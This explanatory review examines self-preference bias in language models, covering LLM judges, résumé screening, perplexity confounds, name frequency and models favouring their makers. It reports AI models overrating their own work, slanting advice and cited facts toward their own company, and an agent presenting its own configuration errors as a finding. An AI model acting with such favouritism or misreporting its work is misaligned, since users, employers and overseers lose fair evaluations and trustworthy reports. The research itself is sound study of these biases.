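A false belief about the final answer is therefore not enough to explain these three judges' preference. They may still have found their own reasoning more convincing because it contained wrong steps that they would repeat. Two models can both choose B for different reasons, and the judge's own explanation will usually be the more familiar one.

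### Do hiring models favour their own résumés?

Researchers have also claimed to find self-preference in hiring, where applicants use language models to write résumés and employers use them to screen applications. In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang took 2,245 résumés that people had written before such models were common. They removed the summary at the top of each résumé and had each of nine models write a new one from the rest. Each model then chose between its own summary and the human one.

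GPT-4o chose its own summary over the person's almost 99 percent of the time. Xu and colleagues then adjusted for measurable features of the text, including length, tone, grammar and similarity to the rest of the résumé. They report the percentage of choices going to the model's summary minus the percentage going to the person's, so 0 means no preference. After adjustment, this gap was between 67 and 82 points for the larger models. GPT-4o's gap of 82 points means it would choose its own summary about 91 percent of the time and the person's about 9 percent.

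The adjustment only partly controls for the possibility that a model's own answers are better, because word counts and tone are rough substitutes for quality. Xu and colleagues so also recruited 18 people to judge a sample of the pairs. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 70B consistently chose their own summaries even where the annotators preferred the human one. This pattern corresponds to a high ILSP, with the human-written summary as the reference.

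The experiment lacked a proxy comparison, in which a model chooses between another model's summary and a person's. Each model only compared its own summary with a person's or with another model's. GPT-4o chose its own summaries over the human ones 91 percent of the time. If it also chose DeepSeek's over the human ones 90 percent of the time, only one percentage point would reflect a preference for its own work. This is a realistic possibility, since Żatuchin found almost exactly that pattern in product descriptions.

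The comparisons between models give some indirect evidence. Before adjustment, DeepSeek-V3 chose its own summaries over GPT-4o's by a margin of 28 points, but GPT-4o preferred DeepSeek's by an even larger margin, 39 points, so DeepSeek's choice may reflect quality rather than self-preference. After adjustment, DeepSeek favoured itself by 12 points over GPT-4o and 15.5 over Llama, while Llama showed little preference for itself. When Xu and colleagues used the human verdicts to control for quality, no model had a statistically significant preference for its own summaries over another model's. However, the samples were small enough that a substantial bias could have gone undetected. Llama's estimated preference for its own summaries over GPT-4o's, for example, was 13 points, with a 95 percent interval from −22 to 47.

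Xu and colleagues attribute the effect partly to models recognising their own text, and tested two remedies aimed at this, but neither is specific to self-recognition. The first was an instruction not to consider whether a human or an AI had written the résumé. It reduced Llama's gap from 79 to 30 points and GPT-4o's from 82 to 61, but it applies to all model-written text, so it should also weaken a preference for other models' summaries. The second was a majority vote with two small models that had little self-preference. This reduced GPT-4o's gap to 30 points, but adding two voters choosing at random would halve any preference, whatever its cause.

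The study supports warning employers that screening with these models disadvantages people who write their own résumés, even if the models don't favour their own output in particular. In simulated hiring rounds, each with five human-written and five model-written summaries competing for four interviews, applicants with model-written summaries were 23 to 60 percent more likely to make the shortlist, depending on the occupation. The evidence is much weaker for advising applicants to find out which model an employer uses and write with the same one.

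Xu and colleagues could run the missing comparison with the summaries they already have. They would only need to show each judge the other models' summaries beside the human originals, then subtract the judge's preference for those models' summaries from its preference for its own.

### Choosing between a model's work and better human work

Much newer models could take a similar test on work of known quality. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, gives models tasks from its staff's work and grades the results by the standard it applies to employees. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reported that none of six models met that standard. Suppose one of these models had to choose between its own work and an employee's better version, and chose its own.

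A fair and competent judge would have chosen the employee's version, so the quality of the model's own answer could not explain its vote. But the model might have failed to recognise what made the employee's version better, just as it had failed to produce anything as good.

An earlier round of the project shows how this could happen. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a pilot experiment in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra set the length limit on other models' responses too low, so that 22 percent of the runs returned no answer. Astra then presented those failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. A judge that makes the same mistake when it reviews the report will count the false finding as a strength, whoever wrote it. In a design task, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered graph where Epoch's designer had drawn a simple one. If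 Fable gives the highest ratings to graphs that contain as much information as possible, it will rate its own above the designer's, even if it can't tell which one it drew.

The proxy test would ask Fable to compare another model's inferior graph with the designer's. Six models attempting the same tasks would provide plenty of proxy answers, but the October round had only 11 tasks, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Each judge would have 11 comparisons involving its own work and 55 involving the other five models' work, all based on those same tasks. That could be enough to detect a very large surplus, but not one of a few points, like most of those that Roytburg and colleagues found.

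The distinction matters to anyone who lets a model review its own work. If being the author makes the model overrate the work, a different model should be a better reviewer. But if both models overlook the same flaws, changing the reviewer will not help, and a person still has to check the result.

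## Separating self-preference from familiarity

Three judges still preferred their own wrong answers to proxy answers with the same mistake, perhaps because their own wording was more familiar to them. A judge that favours familiar text, whoever wrote it, will often choose its own answer because that answer is usually the most familiar.

Names raise a similar problem. A model's own text is familiar because it follows the model's habits, but a name's familiarity comes from how often other people have written it, so text and names need different controls.

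### Measuring how familiar a text is

The usual measure is perplexity: the product of a text's token probabilities, raised to the power −1/n for a text of n tokens.

Suppose a judge compares two correct answers to the question "What colour is the sky?" The probabilities are invented, and each word counts as one token.

| Answer | Token probabilities | Product | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is blue | 0.4, 0.625, 0.5 | 0.125 | 2.0 |
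| It looks azure | 0.4, 0.1, 0.05 | 0.002 | 7.9 |

If the judge picks "It is blue", it may be favouring plain English, predictable text or its own work, since it would probably have written the same answer.

A model trained mostly on poetry might assign "azure" a higher probability than "blue". Researchers therefore have to calculate perplexity from the judge's own probabilities. They should also include the question as context, because it makes "blue" much more likely than it would be elsewhere.

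Low perplexity does not mean that a text was in the model's training data. *Low-Perplexity LLM-Generated Sequences and Where To Find Them* (2025) reports that only about 40 percent of the six-token sequences a model generated with low perplexity had an exact match in the training data.

### Do judges favour predictable text?

The perplexity account of self-preference comes from Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*. They used 33,000 conversations from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' replies to the same message. Eight of the models that had written the replies also served as judges. GPT-4 agreed with people 94.5 percent of the time when they preferred its reply, but only 42.5 percent of the time when they preferred the other model's. This difference of 52 percentage points was the largest bias among the eight judges.

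Wataoka and colleagues could calculate perplexity for six of the judges. They grouped the pairs of replies by the difference in perplexity and compared the judges' votes with people's in each group. Four judges favoured the more predictable reply more strongly than people did. When the difference in perplexity was the same, these four voted in much the same way whether or not one of the replies was their own. For all six judges, their own replies were more predictable on average than other models'. A judge could therefore favour its own text without identifying it, just by favouring predictable text.

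The researchers also had several Llama models judge the replies. These models had written none of the replies, but they too favoured low perplexity more than people did. This is good evidence that a model can show the preference even when none of the replies it judges are its own.

It is weaker evidence that perplexity explains self-preference. GPT-4 had the largest bias, but the researchers had to leave it out because they could not obtain its perplexities. Of the six judges they did analyse, only Vicuna-13B and Koala-13B had a clear bias. Another, oasst-pythia-12b, does not fit the explanation well, because its measured self-preference was slightly negative even though it favoured predictable text more than people did and its own replies were more predictable to it.

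*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, a later study, compared texts at similar perplexity. Judges decided whether each answer met each criterion in a list. The researchers measured how often a judge marked a criterion as met when the answer had failed it, then divided the rate for the judge's own answers by the rate for unrelated models' answers. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. For nine open-weight judges, they calculated the ratio using only the quarter of texts most predictable to each judge.

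| Benchmark | Ratio among the most predictable texts | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 1.48 | 1.10 to 2.61 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 1.03 | 1.01 to 1.06 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 0.94 | 0.89 to 1.03 |

On programming tasks, judges were still about 50% more likely to excuse their own failures than other models'. This self-preference almost disappeared on medical conversations, and there was no sign of it on instructions. Familiarity could still explain the programming result, because a quarter of all texts covers a wide range of predictability, and a judge's own answers may be the most predictable ones within it. The other three quarters contained too few of the judges' own answers to give reliable ratios.

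Perplexity may also miss part of what makes a text familiar. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) examined a judge, M-Prometheus-14B, that compared answers in different languages. Its preference correlated only at about −0.3 to −0.4 with the difference in log perplexity, which would account for 9 to 16 percent of the variation in its votes. At the same difference in perplexity, the judge was more likely to choose an English answer over a Chinese one than over another English one. So two texts with equal perplexity can still differ in ways that affect a judge's choice.

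### Changing the wording

Researchers can also make an answer less familiar by editing it. In *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, Mahbub and Feng (2025) asked models multiple-choice questions about long passages, and each model chose an option and gave a reason. They focused on comparisons in which the judging model had chosen the wrong option and its competitor had chosen the right one.

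In one experiment, another model replaced two words in the judge's answer with synonyms. The judges then voted for their own wrong answers less often. For four additional judges, the share of correct votes rose by 3 to 7 percentage points. Thirty human annotators compared 500 answers before and after the change and showed no preference for either version, so the edits probably had not made the answers worse.

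Mahbub and Feng conclude that the edits worked by making it harder for the judges to recognise their own text. Their evidence is that the same edits had a much larger effect when a judge assessed its own answer than when it assessed answers by two other models. But this control does not rule out familiarity because, as they note, small edits tend to raise a text's perplexity more for the model that wrote it. A judge that merely favours predictable text should therefore also react more strongly to edits in its own answers.

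Their next experiment is harder to reconcile with the perplexity account. After each judge rewrote its competitor's answer in its own words, keeping the meaning, the judges voted for their own wrong answers more often than before. The perplexity account predicts the opposite, because rewriting should have made the competitor's answer more predictable to the judge and so more attractive. Mahbub and Feng suggest that with the difference in style gone, the judges relied more on which answer they agreed with. But they did not measure perplexity, and their human check covered the synonym edits, not the rewritten answers. If rewriting made a correct answer less convincing, that could also have reduced its votes.

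They also tested style against belief by pairing the competitor's correct option with a reason written by the judge, and the judge's wrong option with a reason written by the competitor. The three stronger judges became more likely to choose the correct option. The wording evidently affected their choices independently of the conclusion, though they could have favoured their own wording because it was predictable or because they identified it as theirs.

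Some of the self-preference in this setting was probably illusory. When Roytburg and colleagues repeated the setup with proxy answers, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B supported their own wrong answers less than they supported the proxies. Only Llama 4 Scout still favoured its own wrong answers, by 6.5 points, down from 35.3.

### The same argument about search

A similar dispute concerns retrievers, the models that rank documents by relevance to a search. Several retrievers rank text written by language models above human text with the same meaning. Wang, Dai and colleagues (2025) attributed this to perplexity in *Perplexity Trap*. They had Llama 2 rewrite documents at different settings of sampling temperature, which controls how often a model picks unlikely words. Rewrites at lower temperatures had lower perplexity, and the retriever ANCE gave them higher relevance scores, with correlations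 stronger than −0.8 in three datasets.

Small changes in meaning could still have affected the scores, so Wang and colleagues used a two-stage regression. They first predicted each document's perplexity from whether a person or a model wrote it, then predicted its relevance score from that predicted perplexity. Predicted perplexity had a statistically significant effect in ten of the 18 combinations of retriever and dataset, and in all ten, lower perplexity went with higher scores.

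With only one yes-or-no predictor, however, this calculation amounts to dividing the gap in scores by the gap in perplexity. If model-written documents score 2 points higher and have a perplexity 4 points lower, the method estimates that each one-point drop in perplexity raises the score by half a point. It would give the same estimate if the retriever ignored perplexity and favoured a formal tone that models happen to use. The method therefore assumes the claim in dispute, that authorship affects the score only through perplexity.

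Xion and Nejdl (2026), in *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, tested retrievers before and after they were trained to rank search results. They used an index that is positive when a retriever favours human text and negative when it favours model-written text. Before this training, the retriever Contriever scored 19.9 on one dataset and 17.7 on another. Afterwards it scored −25.5 and −22.6 on the same documents.

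The documents had not changed, so the text alone cannot explain the reversal. Training might have changed how predictable the texts were to the retriever, but when Xion and Nejdl measured perplexity using the trained retriever's internal representations, it agreed with the rankings at close to the chance rate. Retrievers differ from chat models, so neither result transfers directly to judges, but the dispute shows how easily a correlation with perplexity can be mistaken for a cause.

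### Why common names look better

A study of American tweets shows how name frequency can produce a false measure of bias. In *Negative Associations in Word Embeddings Predict Anti-black Bias across Regions* (van Loon, Giorgi and colleagues, 2022), the researchers used 1.12 billion tweets from 214 metropolitan areas. They adjusted a set of word embeddings to the tweets from each area and applied a standard measure of association:

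s(w) = average similarity of w to White names − average similarity of w to Black names

bias score = sum of s(w) over pleasant words − sum of s(w) over unpleasant words

A high score means that pleasant words lie closer to names typical of White Americans, and unpleasant words closer to names typical of Black Americans. Areas with higher scores also showed more implicit bias against Black people on a separate test of how quickly people pair faces with pleasant and unpleasant words. The correlation was 0.23, and it barely changed when the researchers controlled for poverty, education, population, region and the rural share of households. When they instead controlled for how often Black names appeared in the tweets, the association fell to 0.06 and was no longer statistically significant.

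People use positive words more often than negative ones, and embeddings tend to place words of similar frequency near one another. Common names therefore end up closer to positive words, and rare names closer to negative ones, regardless of what anyone has written about the people who have them. Black names were rarer on Twitter in areas with few Black residents, so the bias score was higher there. Those areas also tended to differ in measured prejudice, which produced the correlation. Van Loon and colleagues conclude that the score was mostly a noisy measure of how rare the names were.

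*Unmasking the Mask* (2021) reports 491,860 uses of "James" in Wikipedia and a large collection of books, about 78 times as many as the 6,292 uses of "Jamal". Chat models represent words in a more complex way than these embeddings, but they learn from text with the same imbalances. If ChatGPT links its own name with good words more readily than it links a little-known rival's, we can't tell from that alone whether it favours itself or a common name. Comparisons of chief executives have the same problem, because some are more famous than others.

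### What else differs between two names

A common name is also more likely to be a single token, while rarer names tend to be split into pieces. The tokenizer, the software that divides text into tokens, has a fixed vocabulary learned from a large body of text. Zimmerman, Hudon and colleagues (2024), in *Tokens, the oft-overlooked appetizer*, explain that this vocabulary has to balance short pieces, which can combine into any word, against long ones, which store common text more efficiently. Whether a name is split also depends on the model. "Nancy" is one token in BERT, an early language model from Google, but GPT-2 divides it into "N" and "ancy".

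An and Rudinger (2023), in *Nichelle and Nancy*, tested whether the number of tokens in a name matters in itself. They put 686 first names into questions about everyday social situations, where changing the name should not change the answer, and recorded which wrong answers misled the model for each name. They then tried to use these error patterns to tell apart names with different token counts but the same typical race and gender. This worked almost every time for BERT, compared with half the time by guessing. Race and gender also left clear patterns among names with equal token counts. The results were weaker for GPT-2 and RoBERTa, and all three models are far older than today's chat models.

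Token counts can also distort the measurement. Suppose a model gives the first token of a two-token name a probability of 0.3, and the second token 0.9 once the first is in place. The probability of the whole name is 0.27. A researcher who reads only the first token will record 0.3, which includes the probability of any other name that starts with the same token.

Many AI products have names that already had other meanings. Gemini is a constellation and a sign of the zodiac, Claude is a French first name, and Mistral is a wind. A model could favour the name Claude because of Claude Monet. A name's frequency does not capture these meanings, and more exposure is not always an advantage. *On The Origin of Cultural Biases in Language Models* (2025) found that models answered questions best about people and things that appeared a moderate number of times in their training text, roughly 1,000 to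 100,000, and did worse with very rare or very common names. The study examines Arabic words with several meanings as one possible source of the difficulty.

Names chosen after a model's training data was collected create the opposite problem. A company often names a product late, so the training data may contain little or nothing about the model under that name, while it contains a great deal about last year's rivals. Later training or a system prompt can supply the name, but not years of articles and forum posts. A fair test then has to account for a rival's greater familiarity, which could hide the model's real preference for its own name.

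### Five controls, in order

The simplest step is to compare the model's name with another that appears about as often in the model's training text and splits into the same number of tokens. Companies seldom publish their training text, so researchers have to estimate frequency from a large public collection of text. This method resembles Simonsohn's matched names for Eric and Erica, but there are only a few dozen well-known AI models to choose from, compared with millions of Americans. Names that appear about equally often can still differ in meaning.

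**Subtract the score in a neutral prompt.** Some names are simply easier for a model to produce. To measure this, a researcher can ask the model to choose between the same two names when nothing good or bad depends on the choice, and subtract that result from the result of the real test. This is calibration. It works better with odds than with percentages, because a model that already picks a name 95 percent of the time has little room to pick it more:

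calibrated preference = ln(own / rival in the test) − ln(own / rival in the neutral prompt)

Suppose that after "The better assistant is", a model gives its own name a probability of 0.8 and the rival's 0.2, or odds of 4 to 1. After "The next name on the list is", the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4, or odds of 1.5 to 1. The calibrated preference is ln 4 − ln 1.5 = 0.98, which corresponds to odds of about 2.7 to 1, or a probability of 0.73 instead of 0.8.

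The word-pairing test that Lehr and colleagues used has a similar built-in control. A model that wrote its own name beside every word would pair it with as many bad words as good ones and score 50 percent. But neither method removes a link between common names and good words, because that link appears only when the prompt mentions something good. The neutral prompt must also leave out any line that tells the model who it is, or the subtraction may remove some of the preference that researchers want to measure.

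An invented name has no history in the training text, no fame and no advertising. Researchers can invent several names with the same number of tokens and choose at random which one the prompt gives to the model. Random choice matters because even a made-up word can sound pleasant or resemble a real one. If the model favours whichever name it receives, familiarity from training can't be the reason. GPT-4o's preference for Kingo, a model that Lehr and colleagues invented, is therefore difficult to explain by familiarity. That result doesn't show how the model treats its real name, so this control complements the others.

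One control is to test the same names on other models. If Claude prefers "Claude" to "Gemini" 75 percent of the time, and unrelated models prefer it 68 percent of the time, only 7 points are particular to Claude. The comparison models should not come from Anthropic or Google, and their prompts should not call them by either name. This test controls for any influence the models share, including unmeasured effects of the names' meanings and fame. It works less well if the other models were trained on older text or split the names into different tokens.

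**Researchers can compare texts at equal perplexity.** For written answers, they can extend the proxy method of Roytburg and colleagues. The proxy answer should be about as predictable to the judge as the judge's own answer, and should also have the same verdict and ideally the same mistake. Researchers can have other models produce many answers to each question and keep those with similar perplexity. They should also match length. In the rubric experiments, the self-preference ratio on programming tasks was 0.90 for the shortest quarter of a judge's answers and 5.32 for the longest, probably because long answers are harder to check.

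### When an adjustment removes too much

Suppose a judge favours its own text by 12 points over equally good text by others. When it compares only texts by others, it gives a 9-point advantage to those that are as predictable to it as its own. One researcher subtracts the 9 and reports a self-preference of 3 points. Another reports 12, objecting that low perplexity is just how the model's own text appears to it.

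The disagreement is about how familiarity produces the 9 points. The judge may prefer predictable text whoever wrote it, and its own text may benefit only because it is predictable. In that case the 9 points are a confound for any claim about self-regard, and a study that did not adjust for them would report an effect that does not exist. Or familiarity may be the mechanism by which the judge favours itself. The judge may treat predictable text as a sign of its own authorship and favour it for that reason, even when someone else wrote it. Subtracting the 9 points would then remove most of the real effect. A study of whether rain makes people late would make the same mistake if it adjusted for traffic jams caused by the rain.

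To separate self-preference from familiarity, researchers need to vary a text's predictability while controlling which source the judge attributes it to. More data of the same kind will not help, since both explanations predict the same votes. An experiment that changes predictability and recognisability together, as the synonym edits did, will not help either.

They could do this with pairs of equally good texts, all by other models, in which one text has low perplexity for the judge and the other has high perplexity. They would tell the judge nothing about authorship in half of the trials and, in the other half, tell it truthfully that another model wrote both texts. The table shows the judge's expected preference for the low-perplexity text under each explanation, in points, starting from an invented preference of 20 points.

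| Explanation | Authors not mentioned | Both texts credited to another model |
|---|---|---|
| Familiarity is a separate cause | 20 | 20 |
| Familiarity acts as a sign of the judge's own authorship | 20 | 0 |

A result in between, such as 12 points, would suggest that 8 of the 20 depended on the judge taking the text for its own. Crediting both texts to the same model prevents the label from favouring either one. The researchers would also have to check that the judge accepted the label, for instance by asking it afterwards who wrote each text. If it still names itself as the author of the predictable text, any remaining preference could still be self-preference.

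In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, labels changed the scores of identical sets of story ingredients, so a belief about ownership can affect scores even when familiarity stays the same. This result doesn't show whether familiarity also affects scores independently of that belief.

Researchers could also vary familiarity by training a copy of the judge on a different author's writing until that writing has low perplexity, without telling the copy who the author is. *Beyond the Surface* reports that the data used in later training can change measured self-preference, so the approach is feasible. If the copy came to favour the other author's text, familiarity could be enough to produce the preference, or the copy might have started to treat that style as its own, so this experiment needs the authorship labels too.

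For names, changing the identity assigned to the model is enough to separate self-preference from familiarity. If a model favours "DeepSeek" just as much when the prompt describes DeepSeek as a competitor, the preference is for the name itself. If the preference disappears, it depended on the name being the model's own.

The right figure also depends on the question. A company choosing a judge to rank its model against competitors should care about all 12 points, since the ranking is unfair whether the judge favours itself or text like its own. Without the labelled experiment, a researcher studying self-regard can't choose between 3 and 12 and should report both.

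## Testing preference for the model's own name

Most of *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* depends on changing the name that a prompt gives a model. Lehr and colleagues released the paper in 2025 and revised it in May 2026. It now covers 72 experiments, with about 41,000 queries to eight models.

One of the three researchers, the psychologist Mahzarin Banaji, helped coin the term "implicit bias". The Association for Psychological Science's *Mahzarin Banaji Is Probing the Black Box of LLMs* recounts that in early 2023 she and a student asked ChatGPT about its implicit biases, and it replied, "I am a white male." A month later it answered that it had none except any inherited from its training data. Banaji thought the model had learned to cover up its biases, as people do. If so, asking a model whether it prefers itself would reveal little, so a test has to be indirect.

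### The word-pairing task

Psychologists use the Implicit Association Test to look for hidden associations in people. People sort words or pictures using two keys, and they respond faster when the things that share a key seem to belong together. Language models have no comparable reaction time, so *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* (2024) measured choices instead of speed. The model receives a list of words and writes one of two names beside each. The study left out tests about the self, such as self-esteem tests, and Lehr and colleagues adapted the task to include them.

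Their list has eight good words, including love, peace and success, and eight bad ones, including hate, war and failure. A pairing counts as self-favouring if it puts the model's own name with a good word or the rival's name with a bad one. If GPT-4o pairs its own name with seven good words and two bad ones, the rival gets the other six bad words, so 7 + 6 = 13 of the 16 pairings, or 81 percent, are self-favouring. The researchers average these percentages over all trials.

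The choice of words can decide the result. *Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?* (2025) had 24 models sort 32 words under "self-interest" or "other-interest", and the negative words included selfish, greedy and egotistical. A model can put "selfish" under self-interest simply because of what the word means, so this list would make almost any model seem to view the self negatively. Lehr and colleagues chose words that don't have this problem. They also tried words that people might use to judge software, such as accurate and unhelpful, and GPT-4o still favoured itself in 99 percent of pairings.

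It is less clear what question the model is answering. In a sample transcript, GPT-4o said it had assigned the names according to "common associations" and "general perceived brand persona". *Could you be wrong* (2025) similarly argues that ChatGPT interprets a version of the task with the names Sara and John as a request for stereotypical answers. A model's explanation of its own answer is weak evidence of what caused that answer. But the model is never asked which name it prefers, and it could complete the task by guessing what people usually associate with each name.

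### With a name and without one

All three models that the researchers tested on public websites favoured themselves. Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 87 percent of pairings against Claude and 93 percent against GPT. Claude Sonnet 4 did so in 97 percent of pairings against GPT and 93 percent against Gemini. Claude's figure against Gemini leaves out 16 of 96 trials, mostly ones in which Claude put its own name beside every word. Including them lowers the figure to 86 percent.

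In the test against Claude, run through the API with no system prompt, GPT-4o favoured GPT in 120 trials and Claude in 118, with two ties. The results varied so widely that in most trials it must have given nearly all the good words to one name. These opposite preferences nearly cancelled out, so the average of 51.3 percent makes it look as if GPT-4o divided the good words evenly.

Something other than a settled preference decided these trials, and the order of the names is an obvious possible cause. GPT came first in half of the trials, so a model that always gave the good words to the first name would produce almost exactly these counts. Splitting the public transcripts by name order would show whether this is what happened.

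If GPT-4o tends to give all the good words to one name, even a slight influence could push nearly every trial in the same direction and produce the later jumps in the percentages. The 94 percent it scored against Gemini under its true name would then show that the influence was consistent, but not that it was strong.

The preference returned with the line "You are ChatGPT, a large language model trained by OpenAI." When the line instead identified the model as Claude Sonnet, GPT-4o favoured GPT over Claude in only 0.4 percent of pairings.

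The researchers also replaced the good and bad words with "me" words, such as I and mine, and "not me" words, such as they and theirs. When the prompt included GPT-4o's true name, the model matched GPT with "me" and the rival with "not me" in at least 98 percent of pairings. This confirms that the model processed the line "You are ChatGPT", though matching "ChatGPT" with "me" after reading that line requires little more than comprehension.

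Lehr and colleagues explain the missing preference by arguing that GPT-4o cannot clearly identify itself without a system prompt. They asked it four questions, 20 times each. In reply to a leading question, it said it was Claude 2.0, which fits one form of what *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (2024) calls identity confusion. But when the researchers simply asked which AI model it was, GPT-4o typically said it was based on GPT-4, and it usually denied being Gemini. So it could generally name the right family, yet it showed no preference for that family in the word task.

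GPT-4o's ability to state its name on request was evidently not enough to produce the preference, and the name may have to be part of the conversation. A researcher could test this by asking GPT-4o who it is and giving it the word list after it answers. The name would then come from the model instead of the developer's instructions, so if the preference returned, it would be harder to explain as the model following its system prompt.

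Another test would use reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. With no system prompt, four of them named their model family correctly in 314 of 320 answers to the same questions. Lehr and colleagues left them out of the experiments with false names because they would be harder to convince that they were a different model. But that accuracy makes them well suited to the word list test without a system prompt. A weak preference would be hard to interpret, since *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that reasoning can itself reduce social bias in this kind of task. A strong preference would be good evidence that a model can favour itself without a prompt supplying its name.

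### Giving two models the same name

Lehr and colleagues tested six models, each under its own name and under a rival's. They report how often each model favoured its real name. The results are more informative if we instead count how often each model in a pair favoured the same name, because we can then compare two different models that have the same assigned identity.

| Pairings that favour | Model | Prompt calls it GPT, Qwen or DeepSeek | Prompt calls it Gemini, Llama or Mistral |
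|---|---|---|---|
| GPT over Gemini | GPT-4o | 94% | 0.2% |
| GPT over Gemini | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 44% | 1% |
| Qwen over Llama | Qwen3 | 99% | 32% |
| Qwen over Llama | Llama 3.3 | 94% | 36% |
| DeepSeek over Mistral | DeepSeek v3.2 | 96% | 61% |
| DeepSeek over Mistral | Mistral Large 3 | 61% | 9% |

For Qwen and Llama, the result depends almost entirely on the assigned name. Changing the name moves the result by 58 points for one model and 67 for the other, while changing the model moves it by about 5. Both models also support the name Qwen when assigned it more strongly than they support the name Llama when assigned that, perhaps because a llama is also an animal.

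DeepSeek and Mistral behave differently. When the prompt calls both models DeepSeek, the real DeepSeek favours that name 35 points more often than Mistral does. When it calls both Mistral, the gap is 52 points. In this pair, the actual model matters as much as the assigned name. As with DeepSeek's result alone, this could come from a stable self or from each company's training about its own product.

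### Companies and chief executives

People's self-regard often extends to groups they belong to, so Lehr and colleagues tested whether the models' preference extends to their makers. GPT-4o favoured OpenAI over Google in 98 percent of pairings when the prompt gave its true name, but in only 10 percent when the prompt identified it as Gemini. Gemini 2.0 Flash favoured Google over OpenAI in 85 percent of pairings under its own name and 44 percent when identified as ChatGPT.

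These results are weaker evidence of a spreading preference than they appear. The line of the prompt that names the model also names the company that trained it, so a preference for OpenAI need not have spread from the model's name. Chief executives are a better test because the prompt does not mention them.

| Model and pairing | Prompt gives true name | Prompt gives rival's name |
|---|---|---|
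| GPT-4o: Altman over Pichai | 38% | 9% |
| GPT-4o: Altman over Amodei | 80% | 67% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash: Pichai over Altman | 96% | 95% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash: Pichai over Amodei | 97% | 96% |

The name in the prompt clearly affected GPT-4o's answers, but it did not make the model favour its own company's chief executive over Google's. The Association for Psychological Science reports that the models pair positive words with their own chief executives, but omits this exception. Gemini already gave Pichai nearly all the positive words, so the test had little room to detect an increase.

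GPT-4o also refused some of these requests. In the comparison of Altman and Pichai, it left 47 of 240 trials unanswered under its true name and 85 of 240 when the prompt called it Gemini. The 29-point difference is therefore based only on the trials it answered. Random assignment made the two sets of 240 trials comparable, but the refusals may have made the answered trials less so.

### From words to advice

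A model that pairs its name with "love" does not necessarily give biased advice. Lehr and colleagues mention earlier research in which GPT-4o strongly associated men with male-dominated jobs but did not systematically favour men when choosing people for those jobs. They therefore also had GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash rate job candidates, security software and a medical chatbot on seven-point scales. The researchers varied both the AI model praised in each text and the name in the system prompt, which produced 11,520 queries.

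In 20 of 24 comparisons, the models gave significantly higher ratings to the option tied to their assigned name. The differences were usually under a quarter of a point. For example, GPT-4o, when assigned the name ChatGPT, gave the security product an average rating of 5.74 if the product used GPT and 5.62 if it used Gemini. Because ratings varied little between queries, these small differences still affected which option was rated higher. If a rating is picked at random for each option, the option tied to the assigned name wins 65.6 percent of the time.

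That figure combines true and false names, which gave quite different results. Averaging the reported ratings separately for true and false names gives these advantages for the option tied to the assigned name, in points on the seven-point scale.

| Model | Prompt gives true name | Prompt gives rival's name |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.17 | 0.22 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −0.01 | 0.26 |

Under its true name, Gemini favoured the candidate who praised it, showed no preference between the security products, and tended to rate the rival's medical chatbot as safer. These results cancel out on average. All four comparisons that failed to show the predicted preference came from Gemini under its true name. Across both models, the option tied to the assigned name would win about 60 percent of the time under true names and 72 percent under false ones.

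The false names help identify what causes the preference. But someone who uses Gemini through Google's website is talking to a model with its true name, so 65.6 percent overstates what the experiment implies for ordinary use. Even the 60 percent figure comes from choices between options that differ only in the AI model they involve. As with Simonsohn's account of implicit egotism, a tenth of a point can decide between equally good candidates but will rarely put a much worse one ahead.

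The scenarios also mention the rival models prominently. The security proposal describes one model's abilities as "vastly superior", and one question asks how the product compares with its competitor. A model speaking as Claude might dispute the claim that GPT is better and mark down the proposal for that reason. That would still be favouritism, but the scenario prompts it in a way that an ordinary software proposal would not.

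### Do newer models favour their makers?

Researchers have since asked newer models more natural questions about AI companies. Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026), in *Value Leakage*, had a user mention a possible investment in an AI company and ask how likely the AI bubble was to burst within five years. Claude models gave lower probabilities when the company was Anthropic than when it was a competitor. GPT models were neutral, and Gemini 3.1 Pro was slightly biased against Google.

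A model could reasonably take this as a question about the particular company. The researchers therefore also showed models a critical tweet that tagged one company, then asked how likely it was that any company would reach human-level AI using language models. The tag should make no difference, but Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 were more optimistic when the tweet tagged Anthropic.

Favouritism can also affect which facts a model mentions. In another test, a user with an interesting job had an offer of a better-paid but duller one, and asked only for research papers about how much interesting work matters. When the offer came from Anthropic, 50 percent of Claude Fable 5's responses cited a paper on how employees can reshape a dull job, compared with 15 percent when the user was thinking of leaving Anthropic. The model also described the paper as more favourable to moving when the offer was from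 Anthropic.

In *Corporate Loyalty*, Finke and Casper (2026) had 21 models discuss 206 negative news stories about seven AI companies. They found strong evidence that models from xAI, DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI discussed their own company's controversies more favourably than those of other companies, but no such evidence for models from Google, Meta or Alibaba. xAI's models showed the largest effect, 0.15 on a scale where 1 would mean entirely favourable answers about their own company and entirely unfavourable answers about the others.

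These results vary by company and by task, although Lehr and colleagues suggest that self-preference may be universal among language models. OpenAI's models were neutral about investments but not about scandals. Google's showed no favouritism in either setting, although Gemini 2.0 Flash strongly preferred the word "Google" in the pairing task. The models differ between the studies, so the contrast does not prove that the pairing task is misleading, but it does mean that a high score in that task can't replace a test of the advice a model gives.

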